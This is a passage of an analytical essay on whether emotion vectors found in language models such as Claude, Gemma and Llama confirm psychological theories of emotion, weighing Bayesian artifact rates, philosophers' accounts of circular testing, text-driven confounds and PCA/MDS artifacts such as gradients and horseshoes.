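| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

When the artifact rate is low, a match strongly supports both the theory and the method. At a rate of 0.5, it still supports the theory but doesn't change the method's credibility. At 0.8, it makes the method slightly less credible. A reliable method would find a match only half the time, because the theory has an even chance of being true, while an unreliable one would find a match 80 percent of the time.

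In general, a match supports the method only if a reliable method would produce it more often than an unreliable one. If the theory has a prior probability of *h*, a reliable method would produce a match with probability 0.1 + 0.8*h*. When the theory is nearly certain, a match therefore supports the method as long as the artifact rate, the probability that an unreliable method would produce a match, is below about 0.9. The artifact rate must be below 0.5 if the theory has an even chance of being true, and below 0.26 if it is only 20 percent likely, which is why disputed theories make poor standards for testing a method.

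Duhem argued that logic alone can't show where the error lies when a prediction fails, and the same calculation gives a partial answer to this problem. Suppose the theory starts at 0.95, the method at 0.5 and the artifact rate at 0.5, and the predicted match fails to appear. The theory's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.89, while the method's falls from 0.50 to 0.22. A researcher who already has good evidence for the theory should therefore mostly blame the method.

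Precise predictions help because they keep the artifact rate low. Theory predicted that the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, would have a mass of 82 ± 2.4 GeV/c², and the two experiments that discovered it measured 81 and 80. Franklin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this agreement helped to validate the measurements, since a background effect was very unlikely to both imitate the particle and have the right mass. An artifact could much more easily satisfy the prediction that one of the main axes should have something to do with pleasantness.

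### Counting one match twice

With an artifact rate of 0.5, the correct probabilities after a match are 0.70 for the theory and 0.50 for the method. Suppose a laboratory instead assumes the theory is true when it evaluates the method. Under that assumption, a reliable method would produce the match with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. The laboratory would therefore raise its probability for the method to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64, and report that the match had validated the method.

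A psychologist then reads the report, accepts 0.64 for the method, and asks what the match implies about the theory. She correctly starts at 0.5 for T and gets 0.76, which is above 0.70 only because her calculation uses the match twice. If she regards the method as fully validated and treats M as certain, she gets 0.90.

The procedure has no rule for when the two of them should stop. The laboratory could assume the theory again and raise the method's probability further. A second round would raise the theory's probability to 0.81 and a third to 0.84, moving it toward 0.90 without any new observations.

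The 0.64 is correct only for somebody who has independent grounds for being sure of the theory, as in ordinary calibration.

Suppose the laboratory first tests its method on a question with a known answer, which a reliable method always gets right and an unreliable one gets right half the time. If the method passes, M rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A later match with the disputed theory then raises T to 0.77. Circular reasoning raises T to almost the same value, 0.76, without any such test.

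### Matches that would appear anyway

A language model might contain the predicted pattern because people write about emotion as if the theory were true. A reliable method would then find the pattern even if the theory were false. The assumption so far, that a reliable method would rarely find a match unless the theory were true, may therefore be too generous.

Suppose a reliable method would find the match with probability 0.9 whether or not the theory is true. If an unreliable method would find it with probability 0.5 (the artifact rate), the match raises the probability that the method is reliable (M) from 0.50 to 0.64 and leaves the probability that the theory is true (T) at 0.50. The match then supports the method but not the theory. If the artifact rate is also 0.9, the match changes neither probability, even though it looks like a success for both the method and the theory.

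The artifact rate depends on what "unreliable" means. If an unreliable method produced random numbers, it would almost never match human pleasantness ratings as closely as the emotion vectors did, so the artifact rate would be close to zero. But a method may also be unreliable because it consistently picks up something else, such as what the emotion words mean, instead of how the model represents a character's feelings. Such a method would probably find valence too. The match can therefore be strong evidence that the vectors are not noise but weak evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure.

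### Several matches, one method or many

Bovens and Hartmann worked out the general form of this calculation in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). In their model, a reliable instrument correctly reports whether a consequence of the hypothesis holds, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whether or not the consequence holds. The example above is a special case of their model. They used the model to examine the common advice that varied evidence is better than more of the same.

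Suppose the theory makes a second prediction, about another feature of the model, that also comes true. Researchers could have tested it with the same method or with an independent one. At an artifact rate of 0.5, two matches from one method raise the theory's probability to 0.80, and two from independent methods raise it to 0.84, consistent with the usual advice to use independent methods. At an artifact rate of 0.1, however, two matches from one method give the higher probability, 0.98 against 0.96. A poor method would be unlikely to produce even one match, so two matches are good evidence that the method is reliable, which strengthens both results.

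A second match can make a theory less probable. Suppose a method has a 20 percent chance of being reliable and an artifact rate of 0.8, meaning that if it is unreliable, it reports a match 80 percent of the time whether or not the feature is there. The theory starts at a probability of 0.5, and each feature it predicts is uncommon, with a probability of 0.3 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. The first match raises the theory's probability to 0.515, and the second lowers it to 0.508. Both changes are tiny, but the second is a drop because two uncommon findings in a row suggest that the method returns positive results for everything. A probe that finds every theory its users look for should arouse the same suspicion.

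Bovens and Hartmann also considered methods whose reliability depends on the theory under test. In the running example, suppose the method has an 80 percent chance of being reliable if the theory is true but only 20 percent if it is false, perhaps because its designers built the theory's categories into it. At an artifact rate of 0.5, a match then puts the probability of the theory at 0.66 instead of 0.70, and the probability that the method is reliable at 0.60 instead of 0.50. The match supports the theory less because, if the theory is false, the method is probably unreliable, and unreliable methods often produce matches. Bovens and Hartmann found that such dependence can help an improbable hypothesis when the artifact rate is low, so a link between theory and method is not always a defect, but the calculation has to include it.

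Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticizes Bovens and Hartmann's model for treating unreliable sources as randomizers. Bovens and Hartmann had themselves noted that an instrument might instead accurately measure some other feature, in which case their independence assumptions would need to be relaxed. Probes of language models seem more likely to fail in this second way. Two probing methods that both pick up word meaning will agree with each other, and with the theory, far more often than two randomizers would, so their agreement deserves less weight than the figures above suggest.

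### Using a theory to test itself

A test can assume the theory it is testing without being circular. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued this in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), where he called the procedure bootstrapping. Scientists may use a theory to derive an instance of one of its own hypotheses from their data, provided that different data could have produced a counterexample.

Suppose a physicist believes that pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature, but she can't measure the constant directly. She measures a pressure of 100 kilopascals in a two-liter vessel at 300 kelvin and uses the law to calculate that the constant is 0.667. She then heats the gas to 330 kelvin in the same vessel, where the law and the constant together predict 110 kilopascals. A reading of 95 would count against the law, even though she assumed the law to calculate the constant. The first measurement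 alone couldn't test the law, because she would have calculated a constant that fit any reading.

Glymour's condition would allow researchers studying emotion vectors to use a theory of emotion when choosing words or interpreting an axis, as long as the remaining data could still count against the theory. This sensibly corrects the idea that any use of the theory contaminates the test, but the condition is not strict enough. Christensen showed in *Glymour on evidential relevance* that it lets plainly irrelevant evidence confirm a hypothesis.

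The same problem arises with emotion if we add to the circumplex the assumption that a word's position on a model's first axis shows how pleasant the corresponding feeling is for people. Each word on the axis then counts as an instance of a claim about human feelings, and a word in the wrong place would have counted as a counterexample. The test meets the condition because it could have failed, but nobody has observed a human feeling. The link from the model to people rests entirely on the added assumption, which the test does not check.

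In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, Glymour conceded that the counterexamples defeat his formal definition but left open whether a better one might be found. *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* (1995) offers a repair that adds a requirement for varied evidence, following Glymour's own remarks on the subject. In the emotion example, a natural way to meet such a requirement would be to check the linking assumption with evidence about people that doesn't depend on the model.

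### Data used twice

The philosopher John Worrall, developing an idea of Alan Musgrave's, proposed a simpler safeguard called use-novelty, under which data that a scientist used to construct a hypothesis cannot also support it. Data that were already known can still support the hypothesis if the scientist did not use them to construct it. Astronomers had known about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, but he did not use it to construct general relativity, so it could still support the theory.

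By this standard, a match with the circumplex would be open to objection if researchers had looked at a model's axes, searched the psychological literature for a theory that fit, and then presented the fit as support for that theory. The age of the circumplex is not a reason to object.

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, thinks the ban on using the same data to build and test a hypothesis addresses the right problem but is too broad. If someone measures a desk and concludes that it is 150 centimeters long, the measurement is both the source of the hypothesis and good evidence for it, because the tape would have shown a different number if the desk had been longer. Mayo's criterion is whether the hypothesis has passed a severe test, which means that the data fit it and would very probably have fitted it less well if it were false. Reusing data is harmful when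 it makes a good fit likely even for a false hypothesis, as when a researcher tries 20 theories and reports the best one.

In the Bayesian example, if the theory were false, a match would still appear 10 percent of the time at an artifact rate of 0.1, 30 percent at 0.5 and 45 percent at 0.8. A test that a false theory passes 45 percent of the time is hardly severe. Mayo would not calculate severity this way, because these figures average over how confident someone is that the method is reliable. She wants to know the error rates of the procedure itself, and a researcher who can't say how often a method goes wrong has not yet tested the theory severely.

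### Where the accounts disagree

In Claude, arousal corresponds to a mixture of two components. Suppose a researcher uses the ratings of the 45 shared words to find the mixture that correlates best with arousal, then reports that correlation as evidence that the model has an arousal axis. She would be using the same ratings to choose the mixture and to test it.

A follower of Worrall would object and ask the researcher to choose the mixture using some of the words and test it on the rest. Mayo would first ask how much choosing the mixture on the same words could have raised the correlation. If the ratings were unrelated to the components, the best mixture of two components would exceed a correlation of about 0.36 only one time in 20. A reported correlation of 0.7 would therefore pass a fairly severe test against chance, even though the researcher used the same words twice. Mayo seems right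 about this case, although the answer would change if the researcher had also tried every layer and kept the best.

Glymour would be satisfied, because the correlation could have come out low. A Bayesian has no separate rule about reuse and would account for the researcher's freedom by assigning a higher artifact rate to a more flexible search. She also has to say how probable the theory was to begin with, and psychologists would give very different answers for theories of emotion. With an artifact rate of 0.5, a match raises the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.70, but from 0.1 to only about 0.21. Two psychologists can therefore agree completely about what a study found and how good its method was, and still disagree about the theory afterward.

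Researchers who disagree about a theory should find it easier to agree about the artifact rate, because they can measure it. They can apply the same analysis to shuffled ratings, untrained models or simple word embeddings and count how often the match appears. For most of the matches with theories of emotion, nobody has yet published this rate.

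## Could the match come from what people have written about emotion?

Human writing is the most obvious reason a match might appear whether or not the theory is true. To predict the next token of human writing well, a language model must learn which words people use in similar circumstances. "Furious" and "angry" follow similar events and lead to similar remarks, so the model develops similar activations for them. Learning these patterns helps the model predict the text whether or not the writers understood their own emotions.

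Medieval physicians believed that four bodily fluids governed temperament, and that too much yellow bile made a person choleric. A model trained on their books would represent "choleric" close to "yellow bile" and would probably recover all four temperaments, but nobody would take this as evidence that the theory is true.

The gap between what people say and what is true is narrower for emotion, but it exists. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* gives the example of a picture of an amusement park. People know that a trip there is positive even if the picture doesn't make them feel happy. A model needs only that kind of knowledge to write a convincing story about the trip.

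### Pleasantness in words of every kind

In 1957 the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum published a study of meaning that used the semantic differential, a method in which people rate things on scales between opposites, such as dirty and clean, good and bad, or big and small. They used factor analysis, a relative of PCA, to find which scales varied together. Three factors kept appearing: evaluation (how pleasant the thing is), activity (how energetic) and potency (how powerful). Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, recount that the same three appeared for words, paintings, sculptures and sonar signals. Psychologists now usually call them valence, arousal and dominance.

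The two axes of the circumplex are therefore among the main axes of meaning in general. A model that had learned to arrange its whole vocabulary along these axes would show a pleasantness axis among emotion words for much the same reason it would show one among weather words.

Hollis and Westbury looked for these axes in the skip-gram model, a small neural network much simpler than a modern language model. Google had trained it on news articles to predict the words surrounding a given word. The network gives each word its own list of 300 numbers, which stays the same in every sentence. They ran PCA on the lists for 12,344 words and compared the components with human ratings. The fifth component correlated at 0.50 with valence, with "splendid" and "magnificent" at one end and "harmful" at the other. The seventh correlated at 0.38 with dominance. Arousal had no component of its own. Its highest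 correlation was 0.27, with a component that mainly tracked how concrete a word is.

Valence came only fifth because the vocabulary covered all kinds of subjects, including machinery and fruit. It should come higher among emotion words alone, which differ less in other ways. Hollis and Westbury also note that other researchers had accurately predicted human ratings of both valence and arousal from word lists of this general kind. The numbers can evidently contain information about arousal even if arousal isn't one of the main components.

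### What is there before the first layer

Modern language models also start with a fixed list of numbers for each token, stored in an embedding table, so "afraid" starts with the same numbers in "she was afraid" and "she was never afraid". The model's layers then revise those numbers based on the surrounding text.

Hollowell used this table to measure how much of the emotion geometry in Gemma 2 27B exists before the model does any processing. He averaged the token embeddings in each of his 205,200 stories, then built and cleaned emotion vectors from these averages in the usual way. Word order has no effect on an average, so the result depends only on which words the stories contain and how often.

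| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component's correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component's correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained by the first two components | 23.1% and 14.5% | 26.7% and 13.4% |
| Similarity of the "afraid" and "scared" vectors (1 = same direction) | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Hollowell also compared the pairwise similarities among all 171 vectors in the embedding table with those at layer 31. The two sets correlated at 0.88, and the correlation rose only to about 0.89 after the first twelve layers. Squaring 0.88 suggests that the embedding table accounts for roughly 78 percent of the variation in the similarities at layer 31.

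The stories were not supposed to name their emotions, and Hollowell found none that did in a sample of 300. So the "afraid" and "scared" vectors are nearly identical mainly because Claude described both states in the same words.

For valence, the embedding table accounts for 23 percent of the variation in human ratings and layer 31 for 52 percent. By this measure, a little under half of the valence match requires only the choice of words. The embedding table also produces nearly the same split of variance between the first two components. This makes the split less impressive as evidence, though Hollowell counts it among his closest agreements with the study of Claude.

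In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the baseline in six Gemma 2 models. The correlation with valence was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all six, and the correlation with arousal was never statistically significant. The valence correlation depends heavily on the cleaning step, which removes directions common in emotionally neutral text. Without that step, it was near zero in the four smaller models and 0.38 in the two largest.

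The same paper includes an even simpler baseline, which uses word counts and no language model. Hollowell divided the story topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion's vector from one half with its vector from the other. Word counts identified the right emotion out of 171 about 88 percent of the time, as often as the models' own vectors did.

On this evidence, the network strengthened the valence axis and built most of the arousal axis. Hollowell concludes that the network "has to build arousal for itself", but his measurement doesn't fully support that. He looked for arousal only on the second component, and earlier work on word vectors suggests that it could be spread across many others. A regression on several components of the embedding vectors together would show how much arousal information the network starts with.

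Anything the later layers add also comes from training on text. A model that combines "hands", "shaking" and "couldn't stop" into a representation of agitation uses more than individual words, but it still relies on how people describe agitation. The baseline separates the effects of word choice from those of context, but it cannot show whether the match reflects emotion itself or only how people write about it.

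### When the model supplies the scores

Another kind of circularity arises when researchers take the standard of comparison from the model itself. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues started with Reddit comments that people had labeled with 27 emotions. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over the comments for each emotion and subtracted the average over neutral comments. Then they asked Llama to rate the 27 emotion labels for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. It rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

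Next they ran PCA on the emotion vectors and used regression to find the combination of components that best reproduced these scores. The fit was 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The first component alone reached 0.89 for valence, but no single component did better than 0.54 for arousal.

Suppose Llama had somehow learned that grief is pleasant, so that it gave grief a high pleasantness score and its activations for grief were close to those for joy. The scores would fit the activations just as well. Both come from the same model, so a high correlation shows that they are consistent with each other, and neither has to be right about people. Sun and colleagues correctly point out that this agreement was not guaranteed, since the scores concern bare labels while the vectors come from whole comments. The consistency is a real finding, but only about the model.

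The regression also improves the match because it chooses weights to fit the scores. Ordinary regression on ten components would, on average, explain 38 percent of the variation in 27 random scores, which is a correlation of about 0.6. Sun and colleagues used a penalized regression, which reduces this effect, but they don't mention holding back any emotions for testing.

They replaced Llama's scores with human ratings and repeated the regression, which gave 0.97 for valence and 0.95 for arousal. The old and new valence directions were within about 26 degrees of each other at every layer, but the arousal directions were only within about 50 degrees. Using human ratings removes the model from one side of the comparison, though the fit still describes the same 27 emotions.

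The second check is better because it used ratings from people, and nearly all of the words rated had played no part in the regression. Sun and colleagues used the axes based on Llama's own scores to predict human ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the axes accounted for about half of the variation in valence and 5 percent in arousal. Both correlations are statistically significant, but with so many words, a correlation of 0.04 would have been too.

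The check therefore addresses the circularity for valence but hardly at all for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words don't provide. This may partly explain the difference, but the people who supplied the ratings were also judging single words.

Their steering experiment offers some further support. Adding the arousal direction to Llama's activations raised the arousal of its writing by 0.50 on a five-point scale, as scored by a separate model, with little change in valence. Adding the positive valence direction raised arousal by 0.49, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a known tendency for strongly pleasant or unpleasant language to seem more arousing. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think that the arousal direction affects arousal more than the valence direction does.

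### When the model supplies the stories

In the original study by Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude wrote the stories and then read them while the researchers recorded its activations. Claude's idea of fear could therefore shape both what a frightened character does and how the model represents that character. If Claude relied on a few stock descriptions, the vectors might capture those descriptions instead of anything broader.

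Hollowell found signs of this when he ran his vectors on 47,274 documents from other sources. He listed the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of 16 fear-related vectors. The resulting 320 entries came from only 72 different activation peaks. He writes that at these extremes the whole fear family behaves as "a single racing-heart detector".

His study partly fixes the problem by having Gemma read stories that Claude wrote. Gemma arranged the emotions in much the same way when it read a new set of stories that Claude had written to the same design, so the geometry doesn't depend on a model reading its own writing. But the stories still reflect how Claude portrays fear, and the embedding baseline shows how much of the geometry is available from the words alone. Both models also learned from large collections of human writing that probably overlap a good deal.

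Hollowell tried to rule out an effect of the stories by checking whether emotions with similar vectors also activate together on natural text. They did, with a correlation of 0.907 between vector similarity and co-activation across all pairs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give similar readings on almost any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two measures would agree perfectly whatever the vectors represented.

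Human-written text is a better remedy. Sun and colleagues used it and still found valence on the first component, so the valence axis doesn't depend on Claude's fiction. The arousal axis is less certain. Hollowell reports that his arousal correlation fell to a median of 0.43 when he kept only 27 randomly chosen emotions, which suggests that Sun and colleagues missed the axis because their list was short. He also cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which the arousal correlation was about 0.2 with one collection of stories and above 0.4 with another. Extracting all 171 vectors from human-written stories would help settle the matter, and Hollowell lists this as an experiment still to be done.

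### Is talk about emotion evidence about emotion?

A constructionist can claim the match as a success. If emotion categories are concepts that people learn largely through language, then a system that learns from language should acquire them without a body or any feelings, as language models appear to have done.

Every rival theory also predicts the match. A basic-emotion theorist, for example, expects people to write about fear at length and a model to learn from what they write. The match is about as likely if constructionism is false as if it is true, so it should not change anyone's confidence in the theory. If the vectors had instead fallen into six sharp clusters, constructionists could have explained that too, by saying that English speakers learn six sharp concepts.

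Emotion vectors are also badly suited to testing constructionism's more distinctive prediction, that instances of the same emotion vary widely. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging removes that variation.

The dimensional theorist instead replies that people call themselves tense because they feel tense, so the structure of their talk about emotion is evidence about the structure of their feelings. Feldman Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, observed that the same two dimensions appear in self-reported feelings, in the meanings of emotion words across many cultures, and in ratings of facial expressions. Lisa Feldman Barrett is a constructionist, so dimensional theorists are not the only researchers who report this pattern.

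In *Mental representations of affect knowledge*, Feldman Barrett and Fossum (2001) tested how closely the structure of people's judgments about emotion words matches the structure of their feelings. Sixteen people rated the similarity of every pair among 16 emotion words, then reported their feelings three times a day for 90 days. For each person, the researchers correlated the rated similarity of each pair of words with how strongly the corresponding feelings rose and fell together. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.72, with a mean of 0.55. A second study, with 42 students over 60 days, gave a correlation of 0.57, so the structure of people's feelings accounted for about a third of the variation in their judgments about words.

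The other results suggest that the word circle reflects shared knowledge of a language more than each person's own experience. Almost everyone produced the same circle when judging words, but the structure of their reported feelings ranged from a circle to a flattened ellipse. People who often felt nervous and sad at the same time did not judge the two words to be more alike than other people did.

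Even the shared third may overstate the connection, because the daily reports were also in words. Appraisal theorists have long objected that such reports reveal more about emotion language than about experience. Feldman Barrett (2004), in *Feelings or Words?*, examined this objection in three studies and found some support for it, though her results also fit the view that the reports reflect real differences in feeling. The more recent *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* has the same limitation because it relies entirely on self-report, and it notes that questionnaires and performance-based measures have tended to form relatively unrelated groups.

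The reply is also much stronger for valence than for arousal. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared emotional experiences reported in English and Japanese. Valence ratings correlated at 0.74 between the two groups, while arousal ratings did not correlate (−0.065, with a standard error of 0.062). Reports of specific emotions such as fear and sadness often correlated above 0.9. The two groups may have felt differently activated, or they may have understood the arousal scale differently. Either way, an arousal axis learned mostly from English text might describe only English speakers.

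So the dimensional theorist is partly right, because how people talk about feelings is some evidence about the feelings themselves. But psychologists already had that evidence, and a model that reproduces it can't confirm it, just as a second copy of a newspaper can't confirm the story in the first. A model could still contribute if it revealed a pattern in ordinary writing that questionnaires miss, since a person describing a bad day is not comparing words on a scale. Valence and arousal are not such a pattern, because Russell had already found both by asking students to sort words into piles.

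## Can the mathematics produce the predicted shape by itself?

Some matches don't depend on the training text, because PCA and MDS produce the same few shapes from many kinds of data. Population geneticists interpreted such shapes as records of ancient migrations for about thirty years before they learned this.

### Waves on the map of Europe

In 1978 Paolo Menozzi, Alberto Piazza and Luca Cavalli-Sforza ran PCA on the frequencies of gene variants in populations across Europe. Each component gives every population a score, so they drew a map for each component, shaded by score. The first map showed a smooth gradient from southeast to northwest, much like a map of when farming reached each part of the continent. They concluded that farmers had spread from the Near East, beginning about 10,000 years ago, and had largely replaced the local hunter-gatherers. The alternative was that farming had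 spread mainly as an idea, passed from neighbor to neighbor. Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues later attributed wave-like patterns on other maps to other ancient expansions.

*Interpreting Principal Components Analyses of Spatial Population Genetic Variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) simulated populations that never expanded. The populations sat on a square grid and exchanged migrants with their neighbors at a constant rate. In ten independent runs, the first component was always a gradient across the grid and the second was a perpendicular gradient. The third was typically shaped like a saddle and the fourth like a mound or a bowl. Cavalli-Sforza's maps contained the same kinds of pattern.

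A gradient on a real map could also easily point the way a migration theory suggests by chance. The direction of the first gradient varied across the ten runs, but in about ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs, both runs produced roughly the same first two maps, although their simulated histories were unrelated.

### Why the first component is a gradient

Suppose five villages lie along a road and people mostly marry someone from nearby. The covariance between two villages' gene frequencies, which measures how much they vary together, then declines with distance. In this example it halves with each step.

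| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

PCA assigns each village a score so that the pattern of scores captures as much variance as possible. The analysis first subtracts the average gene frequencies, so the scores must add up to zero, and some are positive and some negative. We can calculate how much variance a pattern captures by multiplying each entry in the table by the scores of its two villages, adding up the 25 products, and dividing by the sum of the squared scores.

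Neighbors have a high covariance, so two neighbors add a lot to the total if their scores have the same sign and subtract a lot if the signs differ. The best pattern therefore changes sign only once, the minimum possible. The scores 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 capture 1.20 units of variance, while the same numbers in the order 1, −2, 0, 2, −1 capture only 0.49.

| Component | A | B | C | D | E | Share of variance |
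|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.56 | 44% |
| Second | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.65 | −0.18 | 0.50 | 26% |
| Third | 0.44 | −0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.44 | 16% |

The first component is a gradient along the road. The second must be uncorrelated with the first, so it is the smoothest remaining pattern, which contrasts the two ends with the middle. The third changes sign three times. With more villages, these patterns come close to cosine waves of increasing frequency. Novembre and Stephens point out that JPEG compression uses the same waves to store photographs. On a two-dimensional map, the corresponding patterns are the two gradients, the saddle and the mound.

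No village in this example was founded by people from another, and the road has no direction. The gradient appears because neighbors resemble each other. The artifact rate for finding some gradient is close to 1.

### The migration happened anyway

Cavalli-Sforza objected to the 2008 paper in an interview. Novembre and Stephens replied in *Letter to the Editor* (2010) that they had not meant to condemn PCA and that their work did not rule out a farming expansion. They argued that a gradient or wave "should not be regarded as a footprint specific to such events".

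A few years later, geneticists could read DNA from ancient skeletons and check the theory more directly. Farmers from Anatolia did move into southeastern Europe from about 6400 BCE and then spread north and west. A person who lived in Ireland 5,000 years ago was genetically closer to today's Sardinians, who have a lot of early farmer ancestry, than to today's Irish. So Cavalli-Sforza was right that people had moved, not just ideas. He was less accurate about the details, because the farmers mixed with the hunter-gatherers, and a second large migration, from the steppe in the third millennium BCE, again replaced much of the ancestry in Europe.

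The gradient was poor evidence even for the part of the theory that survived. François, Currat and colleagues (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture*, simulated farmers spreading across a realistic map of Europe from the southeast. In 19 of the 20 runs in which farmers completely replaced the hunter-gatherers, the first principal component ran from southwest to northeast, at right angles to the expansion. They think the cause is allele surfing. The few people at the front of an expansion start the next settlements, so a rare gene variant can become common there by chance and spread forward in a widening wedge. Neighboring wedges carry different variants, so the largest genetic differences lie across the direction of travel.

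One set of simulations did consistently produce a gradient in the direction the farmers moved. In those runs, the farmers contributed less than a tenth of the final gene pool, and an earlier population had expanded from the southwest. So the theory of near-total replacement, when worked out properly, predicted a different map from the one that seemed to confirm it. François and colleagues drew no conclusion about Europe's actual history, because published gradients for Europe run in several directions and depend on where researchers took their samples.

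PCA is still a standard tool in genetics, with good reason. In 2008 Novembre and other colleagues plotted the first two components for a large sample of Europeans, and the plot closely resembled a map of Europe. In *Principal component analysis of genetic data* (2008), Reich, Price and Patterson accepted that the old gradients might have other interpretations but defended PCA as useful, particularly for studying human migration. In *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (2006), they had given geneticists a formal test of whether a component reflects real population structure or only noise. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) showed that a sample's position on the components follows from the average time since each pair of genomes shared an ancestor.

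These defenses are sound, but they don't justify the original inference. The components describe real differences between populations, but several histories can produce the same differences. When Novembre and Stephens applied the significance test to a simulated population spread along a line, 12 components were significant, although the simulation contained no expansion. The test had correctly ruled out noise, but it couldn't rule out the resemblance between neighbors as an explanation. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built versions of PCA that correct for this resemblance. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (2022) is more critical, and argues that geneticists should reevaluate such findings altogether. It also argues that Cavalli-Sforza's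 group never had a null hypothesis to compare its maps with, which seems a fair criticism even if one doesn't accept the rest.

### How a line becomes an arch

The five villages fall on a curve when plotted on the first two components, with A and E at the tips and C at the bottom. The road is straight, so the curve comes from the analysis. Novembre and Stephens found the same pattern in real data on the greenish warbler, a bird whose populations form a long chain around the Tibetan plateau. The first component followed a bird's position along the chain, and the second followed its distance from the middle.

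Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect, and it is just as common in MDS. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found it in the voting records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between each pair of members by how often the two disagreed across 669 votes, then applied a formula that makes large distances level off, because they trusted the small distances more. MDS then placed the members on two horseshoes, one for each party.

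To explain the shape, they analyzed an idealized party whose members are evenly spaced on a line from left to right. They proved that the first MDS coordinate is approximately a sine curve and the second a cosine curve, which together trace a horseshoe. The bend is not a second political dimension, but the order of members along the curve is informative. In the House data, it mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal the members were.

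Ecologists see horseshoes when they compare samples taken along a gradient, such as soils of increasing acidity. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* attributes them to saturation. Two soil samples with no species in common already get the maximum score on the usual measures of difference, so samples from farther apart on the gradient can't score higher. *LMdist* proposes a corrected distance to address this.

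Classifier accuracy saturates in the same way. Suppose a model arranges five emotions along a single line of pleasantness and doesn't represent arousal at all. The activations for each emotion form a bell-shaped cloud, and the centers of neighboring clouds are two standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier for a pair of emotions is right 84 percent of the time for neighbors, 98 percent for emotions two steps apart, and at least 99.9 percent for emotions farther apart. A researcher who uses these accuracies as distances and runs MDS gets this map.

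| Emotion | True position | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable | −4 | −0.41 | 0.35 |
| Disappointed | −2 | −0.38 | −0.11 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.00 | −0.47 |
| Content | 2 | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Delighted | 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

On a straight line, the four steps of 0.84 from miserable to delighted would add up to 3.36. The measured distance between the two is 1.00, so the line has to bend to bring its ends closer together. The resulting map is an arch with neutral at the bottom, a pleasant arm on one side and an unpleasant arm on the other. With the true distances, MDS would have returned a straight line.

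People tend to rate intense emotions, whether pleasant or unpleasant, as more arousing than mild ones. If they rated these five words 7, 5, 4, 5 and 7 for arousal, the ratings would correlate with the vertical axis at 0.99, and a researcher could easily report that the model had an arousal axis.

### A V in three language models

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had already labeled, and kept the comments on which the model agreed with the label. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish each pair of emotions, and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two. MDS on these distances, for 20 emotions in Gemma and 16 in Mistral, produced a V with neutral near its point and positive and negative emotions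 along its arms. Choi and Weber interpreted this as matching a V-shaped version of the valence-arousal model, which some psychologists now prefer to Russell's circle because strong feelings, whether positive or negative, tend to be arousing. They later found the same layout in Llama 3 70B.

The V might instead be a horseshoe. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, and in Gemma the average over all pairs was above 0.9 in every layer, as it is in the five-emotion example (0.93). Accuracies were lower in Mistral, from about 0.55 to 0.89 depending on the layer, but a horseshoe could still arise there because accuracy levels off well before it reaches 1. If neighboring clouds are only one standard deviation apart, accuracy is 0.69 for neighbors and 0.84, 0.93 and 0.98 for clouds two, three and four steps apart. This is a possibility that somebody should test, not a published refutation.

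Choi and Weber estimated how many dimensions share the variation in the distances and got about 17 for Gemma, out of a possible 19 for 20 emotions. Distances that are all close to the maximum would produce a number like this, because the emotions would then be almost equally far apart. Choi and Weber attribute the spread across so many dimensions to noise and to variation unrelated to the task, and they don't claim that the emotions lie on a low-dimensional surface.

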